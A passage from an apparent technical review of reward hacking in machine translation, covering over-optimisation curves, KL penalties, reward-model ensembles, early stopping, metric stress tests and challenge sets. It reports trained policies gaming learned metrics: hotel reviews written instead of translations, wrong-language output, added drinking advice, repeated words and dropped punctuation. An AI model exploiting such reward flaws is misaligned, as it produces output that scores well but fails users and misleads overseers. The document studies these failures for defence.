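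But LaBSE doesn't protect against copying. A copy of the source is as similar to it as possible, so it gets LaBSE's top score, and neither metric accounts for the language the user wanted. The reward alone therefore can't explain why the model kept to the right language. The policy is a more likely explanation. NLLB-200 only translates, and it receives the target language as a code, whereas LLaMAX3 gets it from a written instruction. The researchers also froze NLLB-200's original weights and trained a small set of added weights separately for each language, while LLaMAX3 learned more than a thousand translation directions at once.

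The KL penalty seems to have mattered little. Setting it to zero changed the best chrF++ score by less than a point in the two languages tested. When Ye and colleagues used BLEU and COMET as the reward, the quality score stayed between 64.4 and 64.9 at every penalty setting from 0 to 0.05. Neither experiment included a reward that was already causing a collapse, so the penalty might still help in that case.

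When Garcia-Estrada and colleagues trained for 10,000 steps instead of about 3,000, Tibetan chrF++ fell from above 20 to below 2. They attribute the drop to how training compares the 12 outputs for each prompt. Once the outputs all score almost the same, dividing by a tiny standard deviation turns meaningless differences into full-sized updates. They avoided the damage by keeping the best version from earlier in training. In Yoruba, the larger model gained 0.12 points on chrF++ but lost 0.006 on a reference-based version of COMET. The researchers suspect reward hacking, but changes that small could easily be noise.

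Readers noticed only the largest improvement. One bilingual annotator per language compared up to 50 translations from before and after training. For Traditional Chinese, the annotator preferred the trained model 68% of the time and the original 8%. The trained model won 20% of comparisons to the original's 31% for Bengali, 35% to 41% for Polish, and 42% to 42% for Turkish. None of these three differences was significant. Bengali had gained nearly 2 points on chrF++, and the researchers acknowledge that some of the changes to its translations may have raised metric scores without improving quality.

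## How far can a metric be optimised before the text gets worse?

Training on a learned metric can also improve the text. *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics* (Shu, Yoo and Ha, 2021) used BLEURT as a translation reward two years before Yan and colleagues found the hotel review, and its models did not collapse. They translated only into English, where Yan and colleagues' BLEURT runs did not collapse either.

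For each source sentence, beam search produced ten candidates. Training raised the probability of the candidate with the highest BLEURT score relative to the one with the lowest, until the gap between them reached a set margin. The other eight were not used in the update, which saves memory.

| Translation into English from | BLEURT before | BLEURT after | BLEU before | BLEU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
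| German | 0.167 | 0.195 | 30.21 | 28.94 |
| Romanian | 0.069 | 0.077 | 34.11 | 34.17 |
| Russian | 0.086 | 0.155 | 34.20 | 33.07 |
| Japanese | 0.154 | 0.202 | 28.81 | 20.75 |

Crowd workers then compared translations from before and after training. Three workers judged each comparison, and there were 50 comparisons each for German, Russian and Japanese. Across the three languages, the trained model's translation covered more of the meaning in 23% of comparisons and less in 17%. It conveyed the meaning more accurately in 24% and less accurately in 22%, and was more fluent in 21% and less fluent in 21%.

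The coverage result, which Shu and colleagues call a clear sign of improvement, is about 34 wins against 26 losses, and chance alone would produce a gap that large more than a fifth of the time. Models trained on a version of BLEU did at least as well against the same starting models, with 26% wins to 16% losses on accuracy of meaning, so the evaluation doesn't show that BLEURT is the better reward. The Japanese model lost 8 BLEU points and the workers still judged it about level with the original, which suggests that a large drop in BLEU can do little harm.

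### The over-optimisation curve

Finding where the gains stop requires measuring the text's true quality at many points in training, and paying people to do that is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its score, which they called the gold score, as the true quality. They used this gold model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels. Finally, they trained a policy to maximise a small model's score while tracking the gold score.

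The small model's score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, this curve fitted the gold score best:

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)}$$

The distance $d$ and the gold score are both 0 for the starting policy, and the gold score is scaled to have a standard deviation of 1. The constant $\alpha$ sets how quickly the score rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how strongly over-optimisation lowers it.

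Suppose $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$:

| Distance $d$ | KL divergence $d^2$ | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.31 |
| 2.72 | 7.4 | 1.36 |
| 4 | 16 | 1.23 |
| 6 | 36 | 0.62 |
| 7.39 | 54.6 | 0 |

The score peaks where its slope is zero, at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, which is $e \approx 2.72$ here. The score there is $\beta d$, or 1.36. The gain falls to zero at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta}$, or 7.39 here, which is always $e$ times the distance to the peak. The curve is flat near the peak, so stopping at $d = 2$ lowers the score by only 4% and uses about half as much KL divergence as reaching the peak.

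The formula wrongly gives an infinite slope at the start of training. Gao and colleagues tried versions without this problem, but those fitted worse or needed an extra constant.

They found a different curve for best-of-n sampling, in which the policy stays as it is, writes $n$ answers, and the reward model picks one:

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

They chose this form from data with $n$ up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same reward, so a KL divergence that is safe for one method is a poor guide to what is safe for the other.

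### Why the gold score falls

Random error in the reward model can't explain the fall. Suppose its score is the true quality $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, both bell-shaped with mean zero. Among answers with score $s$, the average true quality is then

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X + Z = s] = s\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

When text quality and the metric's noise have equal variances, half of every gain in reward is real improvement and the other half is noise selected by the search. The text still gets better as the reward rises.

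Quality falls only if the reward model's errors grow as the policy moves away from the model's training data, as they did in the Sudoku experiments. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the $\beta$ term to such errors and link $\alpha$ to noise. The experiments did not separately test this interpretation of the fitted constants.

### Larger reward models and more data

In reinforcement learning, $\beta$ fell smoothly as the reward model grew, while $\alpha$ stayed about the same. If $\beta$ fell from 0.5 to 0.4 in the example, the peak would move from $d = 2.72$ to $d = 4.48$, and its height would rise from 1.36 to 1.79.

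More comparisons also helped, though less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Showing a model the same 2,000 comparisons four times did not change the gold score, while 8,000 different comparisons raised it substantially.

A larger policy did not over-optimise faster, as the scores of policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at nearly the same KL divergence. The larger one gained less because it started from a higher score. Only two sizes were tested, so this is weak evidence about much larger policies.

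All of these models belonged to the GPT-3 family, which is now several generations old. The gold model also had the same design as the reward models it was used to check. If they shared a flaw, the gold score would not reveal it, and the curve would show less over-optimisation than human judges would find.

The formula can also be used to estimate how much fresh labels help. If developers divide training into $k$ equal stretches and train a new reward model before each, the final score rises by $\beta d \log k$, provided that the constants stay the same and the distances add up. At the peak in the example, two stretches would add 0.94 and four would add 1.88. Each further 0.94 requires doubling the number of labelling rounds. Gao and colleagues derived this result from their assumptions but did not test it experimentally. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, also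 states that retraining slows over-optimisation with diminishing gains.

### Later tests of the curve

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the curve from reinforcement learning to methods that train a policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score. The typical error of the fit was half that of a quadratic curve.

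In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, returned to the amount of data, for which the original study had found no clean rule. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters, and the reward models that learned from its labels have 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They also proved an upper limit on the gain in true quality for a simplified setting in which the qualities of possible answers follow a bell curve:

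$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

$K$ is the KL divergence the policy may use, $M$ the number of comparisons, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of quality, and $p$ the share of all answers that suit a given prompt. The limit is the smaller of the two quantities. Collecting ten times as many comparisons raises the second quantity by about 2.3, which allows only about 2.3 more units of KL divergence.

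The experiments varied $M$ from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and the best gold score grew in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, which increases by only 40% over that range. This form explained 97% to 99% of the variation when the labels had no noise. For the smallest reward model, plain $\log M$ fitted about equally well, so the exact form is less certain than the slow growth. Every dataset had 300 comparisons per prompt, so the smallest covered two prompts and the largest 1,000. Some of the benefit of more data may therefore come from more varied prompts.

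The theory explains why gains level off, but not why the gold score falls. Its reward model assigns each answer the average quality implied by the data, and maximising such a reward can never lower average quality. The experiments used best-of-n with up to 8,192 answers, and a reweighting of sampled answers that approximates reinforcement learning, but did not train a policy. The original formula for reinforcement learning has therefore still not been tested directly on models of current size.

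### The KL penalty and early stopping

A KL penalty is one way to keep the policy near the curve's peak. When Gao and colleagues increased the penalty's weight, the policy settled at a shorter distance, as it would have with early stopping, but the gold score at any given distance stayed the same. The reward model's score at each distance rose, which widened the gap between apparent and true quality. Gao and colleagues warn that the result may depend heavily on their training settings.

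*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) found that a tenfold heavier penalty (0.1 instead of 0.01) lowered the reward but won more comparisons. Capping the reward at a lower maximum had a similar effect. These results still fit the same curve, because a penalty can help a run that would have gone too far without raising the peak. In the example, a run that would end at $d = 6$ without a penalty scores 0.62, and a penalty that holds it at $d = 3$ more than doubles that score.

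Stopping training early can also limit over-optimisation if there is a way to detect when text quality has peaked. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) used a reward-hacking detector to choose when to stop training Llama 2 7B. GPT-4 judged the resulting model better than those from an ordinary run and a run with a KL penalty.

*EvalStop* (2026) uses a simpler rule for shared training clusters. It ends a job after a set number of consecutive drops in its evaluation score and keeps the best version. With a limit of three and scores of 0.60, 0.64, 0.66, 0.65, 0.63 and 0.61, it would end the job after the last score and keep the third version. On a mix in which 80% of the jobs trained on human feedback, the rule caught 99% of the hacking jobs, and 98% of the jobs it stopped were hacking. A rule based on the training loss levelling off caught 38% of the hacking jobs.

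These figures depend on having an evaluation score that falls when the text gets worse. The reward can't be used for this, because it keeps rising. In Yan and colleagues' English-to-German run on BLEURT, the version with the highest reward wrote hotel reviews instead of translations.

### Groups of reward models

Stopping early limits the damage from a faulty reward model, while a group of them might reduce the faults. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes three ways to combine their scores: take the average, take the lowest, or take the average and subtract a multiple of the variance. Suppose three models score a good answer and a padded one, and the multiple is 1:

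| Answer | Scores | Average | Lowest | Average minus variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.70, 0.75, 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Padded | 0.60, 0.60, 1.80 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.68 |

The average is still higher for the padded answer, because one model badly overrates it. The other two methods score the good answer higher. Taking the lowest score protects the policy as long as at least one model does not overrate the text, but it can also give a low score to a good answer that a single model underrates.

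If every reward model in an ensemble overrates padding, no way of combining their scores helps. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that ensembles did better than single reward models but still allowed reward hacking, because every member made similar mistakes. Ensembles built from separately pre-trained language models did better than those that shared one pre-trained model and differed only in the random seed used for fine-tuning. Separate pre-training is also the way of getting variety that takes the most compute.

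To save memory and computation, researchers have looked for lighter groups of models. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) points out that even groups built from small add-on weights need extra memory and computation. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists designs that share one large network and give each member its own final layer, and others that average several models' weights into one. Members that share most of a network probably share most of its errors too, so they are likely to give less protection.

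### Rules against known bad outputs

Developers can also write rules for failures they have already seen. He, Wang and colleagues did this for quality estimation in *Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback* (2024), two years before WALAR added its language check. They trained LLaMA-2-7B and NLLB-200-1.3B with RAFT, in which the model writes eight translations of a sentence and then learns to imitate the one with the highest reward.

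In three of the four plotted settings, the reward rose while BLEURT, which was not part of the reward, fell. For one Chinese sentence introducing the rule for drinking Red Label whisky, the reward was 2.84 for a correct translation, 5.60 for a version that went on to list five rules for responsible drinking, and 4.58 for a German translation, although the task was to translate into English. Such errors were rare at first, but RAFT trains only on the highest-scoring candidate, so they spread quickly once they received higher rewards.

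The fix gives a reward of minus infinity to any translation that is in the wrong language or whose length is out of proportion to the source, so RAFT never picks one as its training example. This penalty had the largest effect on NLLB-200 for four translation directions involving Ukrainian. Training on one of the quality-estimation models lowered average BLEURT from 59.4 to 41.4 without the penalty, but with the penalty it rose to 65.9. The penalty hardly mattered in several other settings. For example, LLaMA-2 gained about 11 BLEURT points on the same directions and the same reward, with or without the penalty.

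He and colleagues acknowledge that fluent but invented content passes both rules, and that language detectors are unreliable for languages with little text online. A rule can only stop errors that someone has noticed and can describe.

### When the held-out metric moves with the reward

He and colleagues noticed the collapse of NLLB-200 because they had more than one held-out metric. BLEURT fell by 18 points, while the reference-based version of COMET rose by 2.4. The reward was a reference-free version of COMET, so both versions probably overrate the same wrong-language output. He and colleagues add that the public metrics that agree best with human judgments are mostly trained on the same WMT ratings.

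*Adding Chocolate to Mint* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) calls this problem metric interference and measures it without reinforcement learning. Tower-v2, a 7-billion-parameter translation model, generated 20 candidate translations of each sentence, and MBR decoding chose among them using one metric at a time. The table shows the scores for English-to-Chinese translation. The baseline is greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step.

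| Translation chosen by | chrF | BLEURT | COMET | CometKiwi | MetricX-23 (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 43.23 | 72.89 | 87.22 | 81.23 | 1.40 |
| MBR with chrF | 43.45 | 72.78 | 87.15 | 81.16 | 1.42 |
| MBR with COMET | 39.75 | 72.55 | 88.38 | 81.95 | 1.30 |
| MBR with BLEURT | 38.91 | 74.33 | 87.06 | 81.65 | 1.29 |

Each metric's average score is highest for the translations selected with that metric. Selecting with COMET or BLEURT also raises CometKiwi and MetricX scores but lowers chrF scores. These averages alone don't show whether the translations improved in ways that character overlap misses or the learned metrics have the same flaws.

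To separate the two, Pombal and colleagues looked at single sentences. They first compared the 7-billion model with its 70-billion version, whose improvement did not come from choosing translations by metric. COMET and chrF agreed on which translation was better for over 70% of sentences. When they compared translations chosen by COMET with greedy decoding, agreement fell to about 63%, and the disagreements shifted towards sentences where COMET improved but chrF did not. Where chrF was unchanged, COMET rose by almost 2 points on average. Choosing translations with BLEURT also inflated COMET, though by less. COMET and BLEURT scores correlate at 0.75 on single sentences.

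The same distortion appeared in the 2024 WMT competition when the automatic ranking was compared with human ratings. A Tower system that had used COMET to choose its output came first in the automatic ranking for all 11 language pairs, but human raters did not confirm that result. The organisers had built the ranking from MetricX and CometKiwi rather than COMET, but these related metrics still favoured the system.

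Switching to another learned metric did not help in that competition. The researchers measured how closely each metric's comparisons between Tower and the other systems matched those of human raters, where 1 is a perfect match. COMET scored 0.828, MetricX 0.822, xCOMET 0.820 and chrF 0.596. The interference did not affect chrF, but chrF agreed with the human raters much less. A drop in chrF or BLEU is therefore a reason to read the output, not proof that it got worse.

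Their correction, MintAdjust, learns to predict COMET's score from the other metrics on translations selected without a metric, then applies that prediction to translations selected with COMET. In the main test it scored 0.828, the same as COMET, and its lead among the strongest systems was small (0.685 against 0.678). Versions that used only reference-based metrics scored 0.851 to 0.866, but the researchers tried many combinations on the same competition data, so the best of these results may be partly due to luck.

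Interference was weaker when a metric was used only to select training data. A small model trained on the 80,000 examples that CometKiwi scored highest, out of 10 million, improved on every metric, including chrF. Pombal and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning. It optimises a metric more strongly than choosing among 20 candidates does, so I expect the interference to be at least as strong, as the NLLB-200 collapse suggests.

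Optimising for a language-model judge can also lower scores on other metrics. Choosing Chinese-to-English translations with Prometheus 2, a 7-billion-parameter judge, raised the judge's average score from 3.54 to 4.06 but lowered COMET from 81.58 to 80.78.

A held-out metric can give a useful warning even if it shares training data with the metric being optimised. Eisenstein and colleagues found that gains on one reward model could fail to appear on another trained on the same data. Agreement between related metrics is much weaker evidence that the text has improved, as with the metrics that Yan and colleagues suspected of sharing a pre-trained model.

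*Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025) sensibly uses CometKiwi only to select translations, then evaluates them with five reference-based metrics, including BLEU and chrF++. Human raters also check one language pair. Several of the five metrics are closely related to CometKiwi, so the evaluation still depends heavily on the human check.

### What human evaluation can detect

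Human evaluations in this field are often too small to detect modest gains. If raters compare 50 pairs of translations and call half of them ties, 25 decided comparisons remain, and the trained model must win at least 18 of them for chance to be an unlikely explanation. A real improvement with a 60% win rate would usually fall short.

He and colleagues report that professional translators found the trained LLaMA-2 better than or equal to the original in 92.5% of cases from English to Chinese and 87.3% from Chinese to English. The original therefore won 7.5% and 12.7% of the time, but because the reported figures include ties, we can't tell how often the trained model won. Like WALAR's native speakers, the translators compared the trained model only with the original, so their verdicts don't isolate the effect of the rules.

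Raters need to see the right information as well. The crowd workers in the BLEURT study did not have to read the source language and judged mainly against the reference, which BLEURT also uses. If a reference left something out, the raters and the metric could both miss it. Gao and colleagues mention that raters also sometimes choose an answer that only appears to be what they wanted, a problem their gold model could not capture.

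## Which tests show that a metric responds to edits as it should?

Researchers can test a metric before any training starts by editing texts in ways whose effect on quality they already know and seeing how the scores change. Human raters and held-out metrics, by contrast, can only check a policy once it has produced text. These editing tests have exposed serious faults, including a quality-estimation metric that usually scored sentences higher without their final full stop. They are much better at finding faults than at showing that a metric is safe to train on.

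### Three kinds of test

In an invariance test, the edit should not matter, so the score should stay the same. In a sensitivity test, the edit makes the text worse, so the score should fall. A severity test compares two harmful edits, and the score should fall further for the worse one.

Suppose a correct translation reads "The flight leaves at 9 tonight," Metric A scores it 0.90, and Metric B scores every text 0.70.

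| Edited sentence | Effect of the edit | Metric A | Metric B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The flight departs at 9 tonight. | None | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| The flight leaves at nine tonight. | None | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| The flight leave at 9 tonight. | Small error | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| The flight leaves at 7 tonight. | Serious error | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| The flight does not leave at 9 tonight. | Serious error | 0.62 | 0.70 |

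The pass rate is the share of pairs in which the score responds to the edit as it should. Learned metrics rarely give two different texts exactly the same score, so an invariance test needs a tolerance, say 0.02. With that tolerance, Metric A passes one of the two invariance pairs (50%) and all three sensitivity pairs (100%). The grammar slip lowered the score by 0.10, the added "not" by 0.28 and the wrong time by only 0.03. The severity pass rate is 50%, because only one of the two serious errors lowered the score more than the slip did.

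Metric B passes every possible invariance test, but it is useless because it fails every sensitivity test. An invariance pass rate means little unless the same metric also passes some sensitivity tests. A metric that gave random scores would pass about half of the sensitivity pairs, so a metric has to pass more than 50% of them to do better than chance.

### How far should the score fall?

*Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics* (Sai, Dixit and colleagues, 2021) provides 34 templates for editing text automatically across six tasks: translation, dialogue, summarisation, question generation, image captioning and turning structured data into sentences. Each template targets one of 18 criteria, such as fluency or whether someone could answer a generated question. Further templates make harmless changes, such as using contractions or synonyms.

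To find out how much each edit should cost, the researchers asked 15 people with a background in language processing to rate every template from 0 (no difference) to 10 (a drastic change to the sentence). They then compared the human drop with the metric's drop:

$$s = \big(h(\hat p) - h(p)\big) - \big(f(\hat p) - f(p)\big)$$

Here $p$ is the original text, $\hat p$ the edited one, $h$ the human score and $f$ the metric's score, both on a scale from 0 to 1. If people give the edit "add a negation" an average penalty of 8, the human score falls from 1 to 0.2. If the metric's score falls from 0.95 to 0.90, then $s = -0.8 + 0.05 = -0.75$, which means the metric's score fell far too little. A positive $s$ means it fell too much.

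The study covered 25 metrics. BERTScore, the related MoverScore, and BLEURT were among those that correlated best with human ratings. But their scores fell much less than human ratings did when an edit to a translation added a negation, changed a name or number, or replaced a word with its opposite. Most summarisation scores barely changed when an edit reordered or repeated sentences. ViLBERTScore, then a leading metric for image captions, missed changes such as "two girls" becoming "two boys".

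No metric was good at everything. BLEURT and MoverScore handled jumbled words well and BERTScore did not, but BERTScore was better than BLEURT at recognising that "two hours" and "2 hours" mean the same. Human ratings of different criteria were only weakly to moderately correlated in most tasks, so a single score is unlikely to match all of them.

Some of the gaps between human ratings and metric scores are debatable. The raters heavily penalised stock replies such as "I'm sorry, can you repeat?", and Sai and colleagues explain that a chatbot that often gives them is undesirable. That is a reasonable way to judge a chatbot, but a metric that scores one reply at a time has no information about how often the chatbot gives that reply. Each rating also applies to a whole template, so every changed number gets the same penalty, whether a flight time moves by a minute or a day.

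The measure is also sensitive to a metric's scale. BERTScore changes only slightly for most edits, so it gets a large deviation even if it always scores the damaged text lower.

### Does the damaged text score lower?

In *DEMETR*, Karpinska, Raj and colleagues (2022) tested only whether a metric ranks translations in the right order. They took 100 sentences from each of 10 languages (French, Italian, Spanish, German, Czech, Polish, Russian, Hindi, Chinese and Japanese) and translated them into English, mostly with Google Translate. After repairing any critical errors, they made further versions of each translation, each with one new mistake, and checked them by hand. They criticised the checklists for skipping this manual check and for sometimes changing several things at once.

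The set has 35 kinds of edit with up to 1,000 examples each, about 31,000 in all. A minor error leaves the meaning easy to recover, a major one loses some detail, and a critical one removes or falsifies something crucial. Three more edits serve as a lower bound by replacing the translation with a lone full stop, an unrelated sentence or its own words in random order. The last edit replaces the translation with the human reference.

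Accuracy is the percentage of pairs in which the intact translation scores higher, and a tie counts as a failure. The table shows some of the 14 metrics.

| Metric | Critical errors | Major errors | Minor errors | All edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-2 | 76.9 | 81.0 | 47.1 | 66.6 |
| BLEU | 80.3 | 83.4 | 72.5 | 78.7 |
| chrF2 | 91.3 | 92.2 | 83.7 | 88.8 |
| BARTScore | 95.1 | 89.7 | 79.5 | 88.2 |
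| COMET | 96.2 | 93.0 | 93.5 | 94.8 |
| BLEURT | 98.8 | 95.6 | 98.0 | 98.1 |
| BERTScore | 98.1 | 96.2 | 98.5 | 98.1 |
| COMET-QE (no reference) | 84.5 | 76.7 | 89.9 | 85.2 |
| Prism-QE (no reference) | 96.7 | 95.7 | 99.2 | 97.6 |

The learned metrics mostly beat the older ones, but part of the gap comes from counting ties as failures. Standard ROUGE software removes capitalization and punctuation before it counts words, so several of the minor edits leave the ROUGE-2 score unchanged, and ROUGE-2 fails on all of them.

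COMET-QE, the 2021 quality-estimation version of COMET, scored translations without their final punctuation mark above the complete ones 88% of the time, while Prism-QE never did. COMET-QE made this error more consistently than ADEM, whose scores rose for about 64% of replies without punctuation. COMET-QE's accuracy on unrelated sentences was about 50%, the same as guessing. Its successor, CometKiwi, seems not to have the punctuation fault, since it did well on the punctuation pairs in the ACES collection.

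Most learned metrics handled repeated words well in DEMETR. When the last word of a sentence appeared twice, BERTScore, BLEURT, COMET and COMET-QE were right 97.5% to 99.1% of the time, but BARTScore only 78.0%. BARTScore improved to 95.0% when the word appeared four times, the most copies DEMETR tested. That improvement may not hold for longer repetition, because a translation model trained with BARTScore as its reward learned to write "Mallorca!" over and over.

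### Does a worse error cost more?

A metric can get nearly every pair right and still have its priorities wrong. Karpinska and colleagues measured how much an edit costs relative to losing the whole translation:

$$z = \frac{\text{score}(t) - \text{score}(t')}{\text{score}(t) - \text{score}(\text{empty})}$$

Here $t$ is the intact translation and $t'$ the damaged one, and the researchers average $z$ over all examples of an edit. For BERTScore, the average was 0.33 for putting the whole sentence in lower case and 0.044 for a wrong number, so the penalty for the harmless-looking edit was more than seven times the penalty for an error that could mislead a reader. For COMET-QE, the average was 0.46 to 0.72 for repeated words but only 0.16 for a wrong name or an added negation.

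Across all the learned metrics, a wrong number lowered the score by 0.004 to 0.07. The size of these penalties matters more for training than the accuracy figures do, because penalties this small let COMET select translations with wrong years. The ratios are safest for comparing edits within one metric, since a metric that scores an empty translation too high has a smaller denominator and therefore larger ratios.

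DEMETR covers only English output, mostly news and informational text, with one reference per sentence. Every reference translation has 15 to 25 words, so the set can't detect BLEURT's failure to penalise repetition in very long translations or MetricX-24's lower scores for longer text. The metrics DEMETR tested all date from 2022 or earlier.

### Is a missing full stop an error?

Tests disagree on whether removing punctuation should change a metric's score. Karpinska and colleagues count a missing final full stop as a minor error, so a metric fails if its score stays the same, whereas critics of dialogue metrics consider removing punctuation harmless and fail a metric if its score changes.

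ADEM's critics removed all the punctuation from a reply, whereas the DEMETR edit removes only the final mark. Deleting a comma can reverse a sentence's meaning, as with "No, refunds are available", but a missing full stop at the end of a single sentence seldom confuses anyone.

The human raters also answered different questions. In the ADEM study they rated replies in Twitter conversations and gave the unpunctuated ones high ratings. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, explain that MQM generally deducts 1 point for a minor error and 5 for a major one, so a translation loses a point for a missing full stop even if every reader understands the sentence. Most of the 2025 ratings used another scheme, ESA, in which annotators mark errors and then set the overall score themselves on a slider from 0 to 100, so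 they can mark the missing full stop and still decide that it hardly matters. The raters for the 2021 checklists judged how much an edit changed the meaning, and by that standard a missing full stop would lower the score very little.

Even people given the same instructions don't find the same errors. When two annotators marked the same 2025 translations, their marks overlapped with an F1 of only about 12 out of 100 for English to Japanese and English to Chinese.

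Whether the score should fall when a full stop is removed depends on what the text is for. A missing full stop is a defect in a contract or a published translation, but normal in a chat message. People who disagree about this should still be able to agree that removing it must not raise the score, and should lower the score less than a wrong number does. The first requirement matters more for a training reward, because a policy gains from an edit only if the edit raises the score. A chatbot loses nothing by learning to end its messages with full stops, but a translation model trained on COMET-QE would have a reason to drop them.

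### The 2025 challenge sets

Each year, researchers can submit challenge sets to the WMT translation benchmark. These are collections of examples that they expect metrics to get wrong. Metric developers score the examples with their metrics, and the researchers analyse the results. There were four sets in 2025.

GAMBIT+, by far the largest of these tests, is an invariance test for gender. Its source texts mention a job without giving the person's gender, and each comes with a masculine and a feminine translation that are otherwise the same. It covers 33 language pairs with more than 8,500 texts each. Every metric in the analysis scored the two versions differently by a statistically significant margin, but with so many texts even a trivial difference would be significant, so the size of the gap is more informative. The average normalised gap was under 4% for some metrics, over 70% for one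 based on COMET, and over 100% for UvA-MT, which uses the language model Gemma 3. Most metrics scored the masculine version higher overall, but for jobs such as nursing and cleaning the feminine version often scored higher.

The researchers left one baseline out of that analysis because it reads only the source sentence. Like Metric B, it must give both translations the same score, so it would have shown no gender bias.

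CoDrift is a sensitivity test with 3,326 examples. A language model wrote translations that begin faithfully and then continue into fluent but irrelevant text. CometKiwi, MetricX and other quality-estimation metrics often gave them high scores. He et al. had seen a policy exploit this weakness a year earlier, in the whisky translation that ran on into drinking advice. A metric that fails on CoDrift therefore has a weakness that a policy has already exploited during training.

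The third set, MSLC25, includes empty strings, text in the wrong language and mixtures of languages. Some metrics gave unexpected scores, but the set has only 369 examples. The fourth, SSA-MTE, covers 11 language pairs involving African languages and contains human ratings instead of edits. Most metrics had correlations with the ratings below 0.4, and around 0.1 for Portuguese–Emakhuwa. Even chrF did about as well as MetricX-25, the strongest trained submission.

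On the ordinary 2025 test data, strong language-model judges were best at ranking whole translation systems. On single segments, both they and the trained metrics that had led in recent years did worse than three older reference-based metrics (chrF, BERTScore and YiSi-1, which also compares word vectors). Lavie and colleagues call this surprising and think harder texts, longer segments and the switch to ESA may partly explain it. If the result holds up, it weakens the case for using language-model judges or trained metrics as rewards.

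The 2026 results are due when WMT (2026) meets in Budapest on 28 and 29 October. The programme on Machine Translate lists a findings paper whose title describes compact open models as competitive quality evaluators. WMT's *Task description* now limits each challenge-set submission to a million tokens. GAMBIT+ had 289,443 items, which would have to average fewer than four tokens each to fit, so a new challenge set covering as many languages will need far fewer examples of each.

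### Failures that only a policy finds

A fixed test suite covers only the failures its designers thought of, and they would hardly have thought to test BLEURT on a clumsy German hotel review. Even a tested failure can return in a new form. For example, MetricX-24 failed to detect the repetition when a small model put a label between two copies of its translation.

The suites also start from a decent text and usually damage it in one place, whereas a policy can change everything at once and generates far more texts. The training run that made LLaMAX3 answer in the wrong language sampled about two million texts in one pass over its data, compared with 31,000 in DEMETR.

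Even when a suite covers an edit, a perfect result doesn't rule out rare failures. A metric that is right on all 1,000 examples could still have a true failure rate as high as about 0.3% (the usual 95% limit, three divided by the number of examples). That rate is negligible when the metric grades finished systems, but it can matter when the metric is the training reward. The Sudoku policy learned to exploit a kind of grid that it had at first written only about once in a thousand.

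Failing a test is much more informative than passing one. COMET-QE's inability to tell a translation from an unrelated sentence is reason enough not to use it as the only reward, and a test can reveal this in minutes, without a training run. Researchers can also turn each failure that a policy exploits into a test for the next metric, though the tests will always lag behind the exploits that policies find.

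## Can a metric be changed so that empty edits no longer pay?

Developers can repair a metric that rewards empty edits by training it on examples of bad text or by basing it on a formula that gives such edits no credit. Training works well for failures developers have thought of. A formula can also cover edits nobody has thought of, but the mathematics behind it applies to an ideal score that real metrics only estimate.

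### Training on known failures

Juraska and colleagues made artificial examples for MetricX-24 using WMT data from 2015 to 2022. For most types of failure, they altered the translations in 500 examples per language pair and gave each altered translation a penalty from 0 (perfect) to 25 (worst).

| Type | How they made it | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Empty translation | An empty string | 25 |
| Gibberish | Random words from the references in that language | 25 |
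| Fluent but unrelated | The reference for some other source text | 25 |
| Undertranslation | One sentence removed, or 20–80% of the words cut from the end | 5–25 |
| Duplication | The translation written out twice | 25 |
| Missing punctuation | The reference without its final mark | 1 |
| Perfect translation | The reference itself | 0 |

The artificial examples include translations with missing punctuation, 250 for each of 11 closing marks, and the doubled translations that the researchers later left out of training. Artificial examples were a small part of the data, with one of each type for every 100 human-rated translations in the first phase of training and one for every 5,000 in the second.

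The table shows how often the metric scored the intact text higher on a test set the researchers built from 2023 data in the style of DEMETR. It compares two versions of the metric that differ only in whether training included the artificial examples. MetricX-24 works with or without a reference.

| Type | With a reference: before | After | Without a reference: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
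| Empty translation | 53.6% | 97.3% | 66.1% | 93.7% |
| Gibberish | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| Fluent but unrelated | 92.1% | 98.7% | 95.3% | 99.4% |
| Undertranslation | 82.3% | 96.3% | 93.5% | 97.3% |
| Duplication | 99.6% | 99.4% | 97.9% | 98.1% |
| Missing punctuation | 85.6% | 82.4% | 73.9% | 69.3% |
| Reference above a system's translation | 72.9% | 75.1% | 62.6% | 64.1% |

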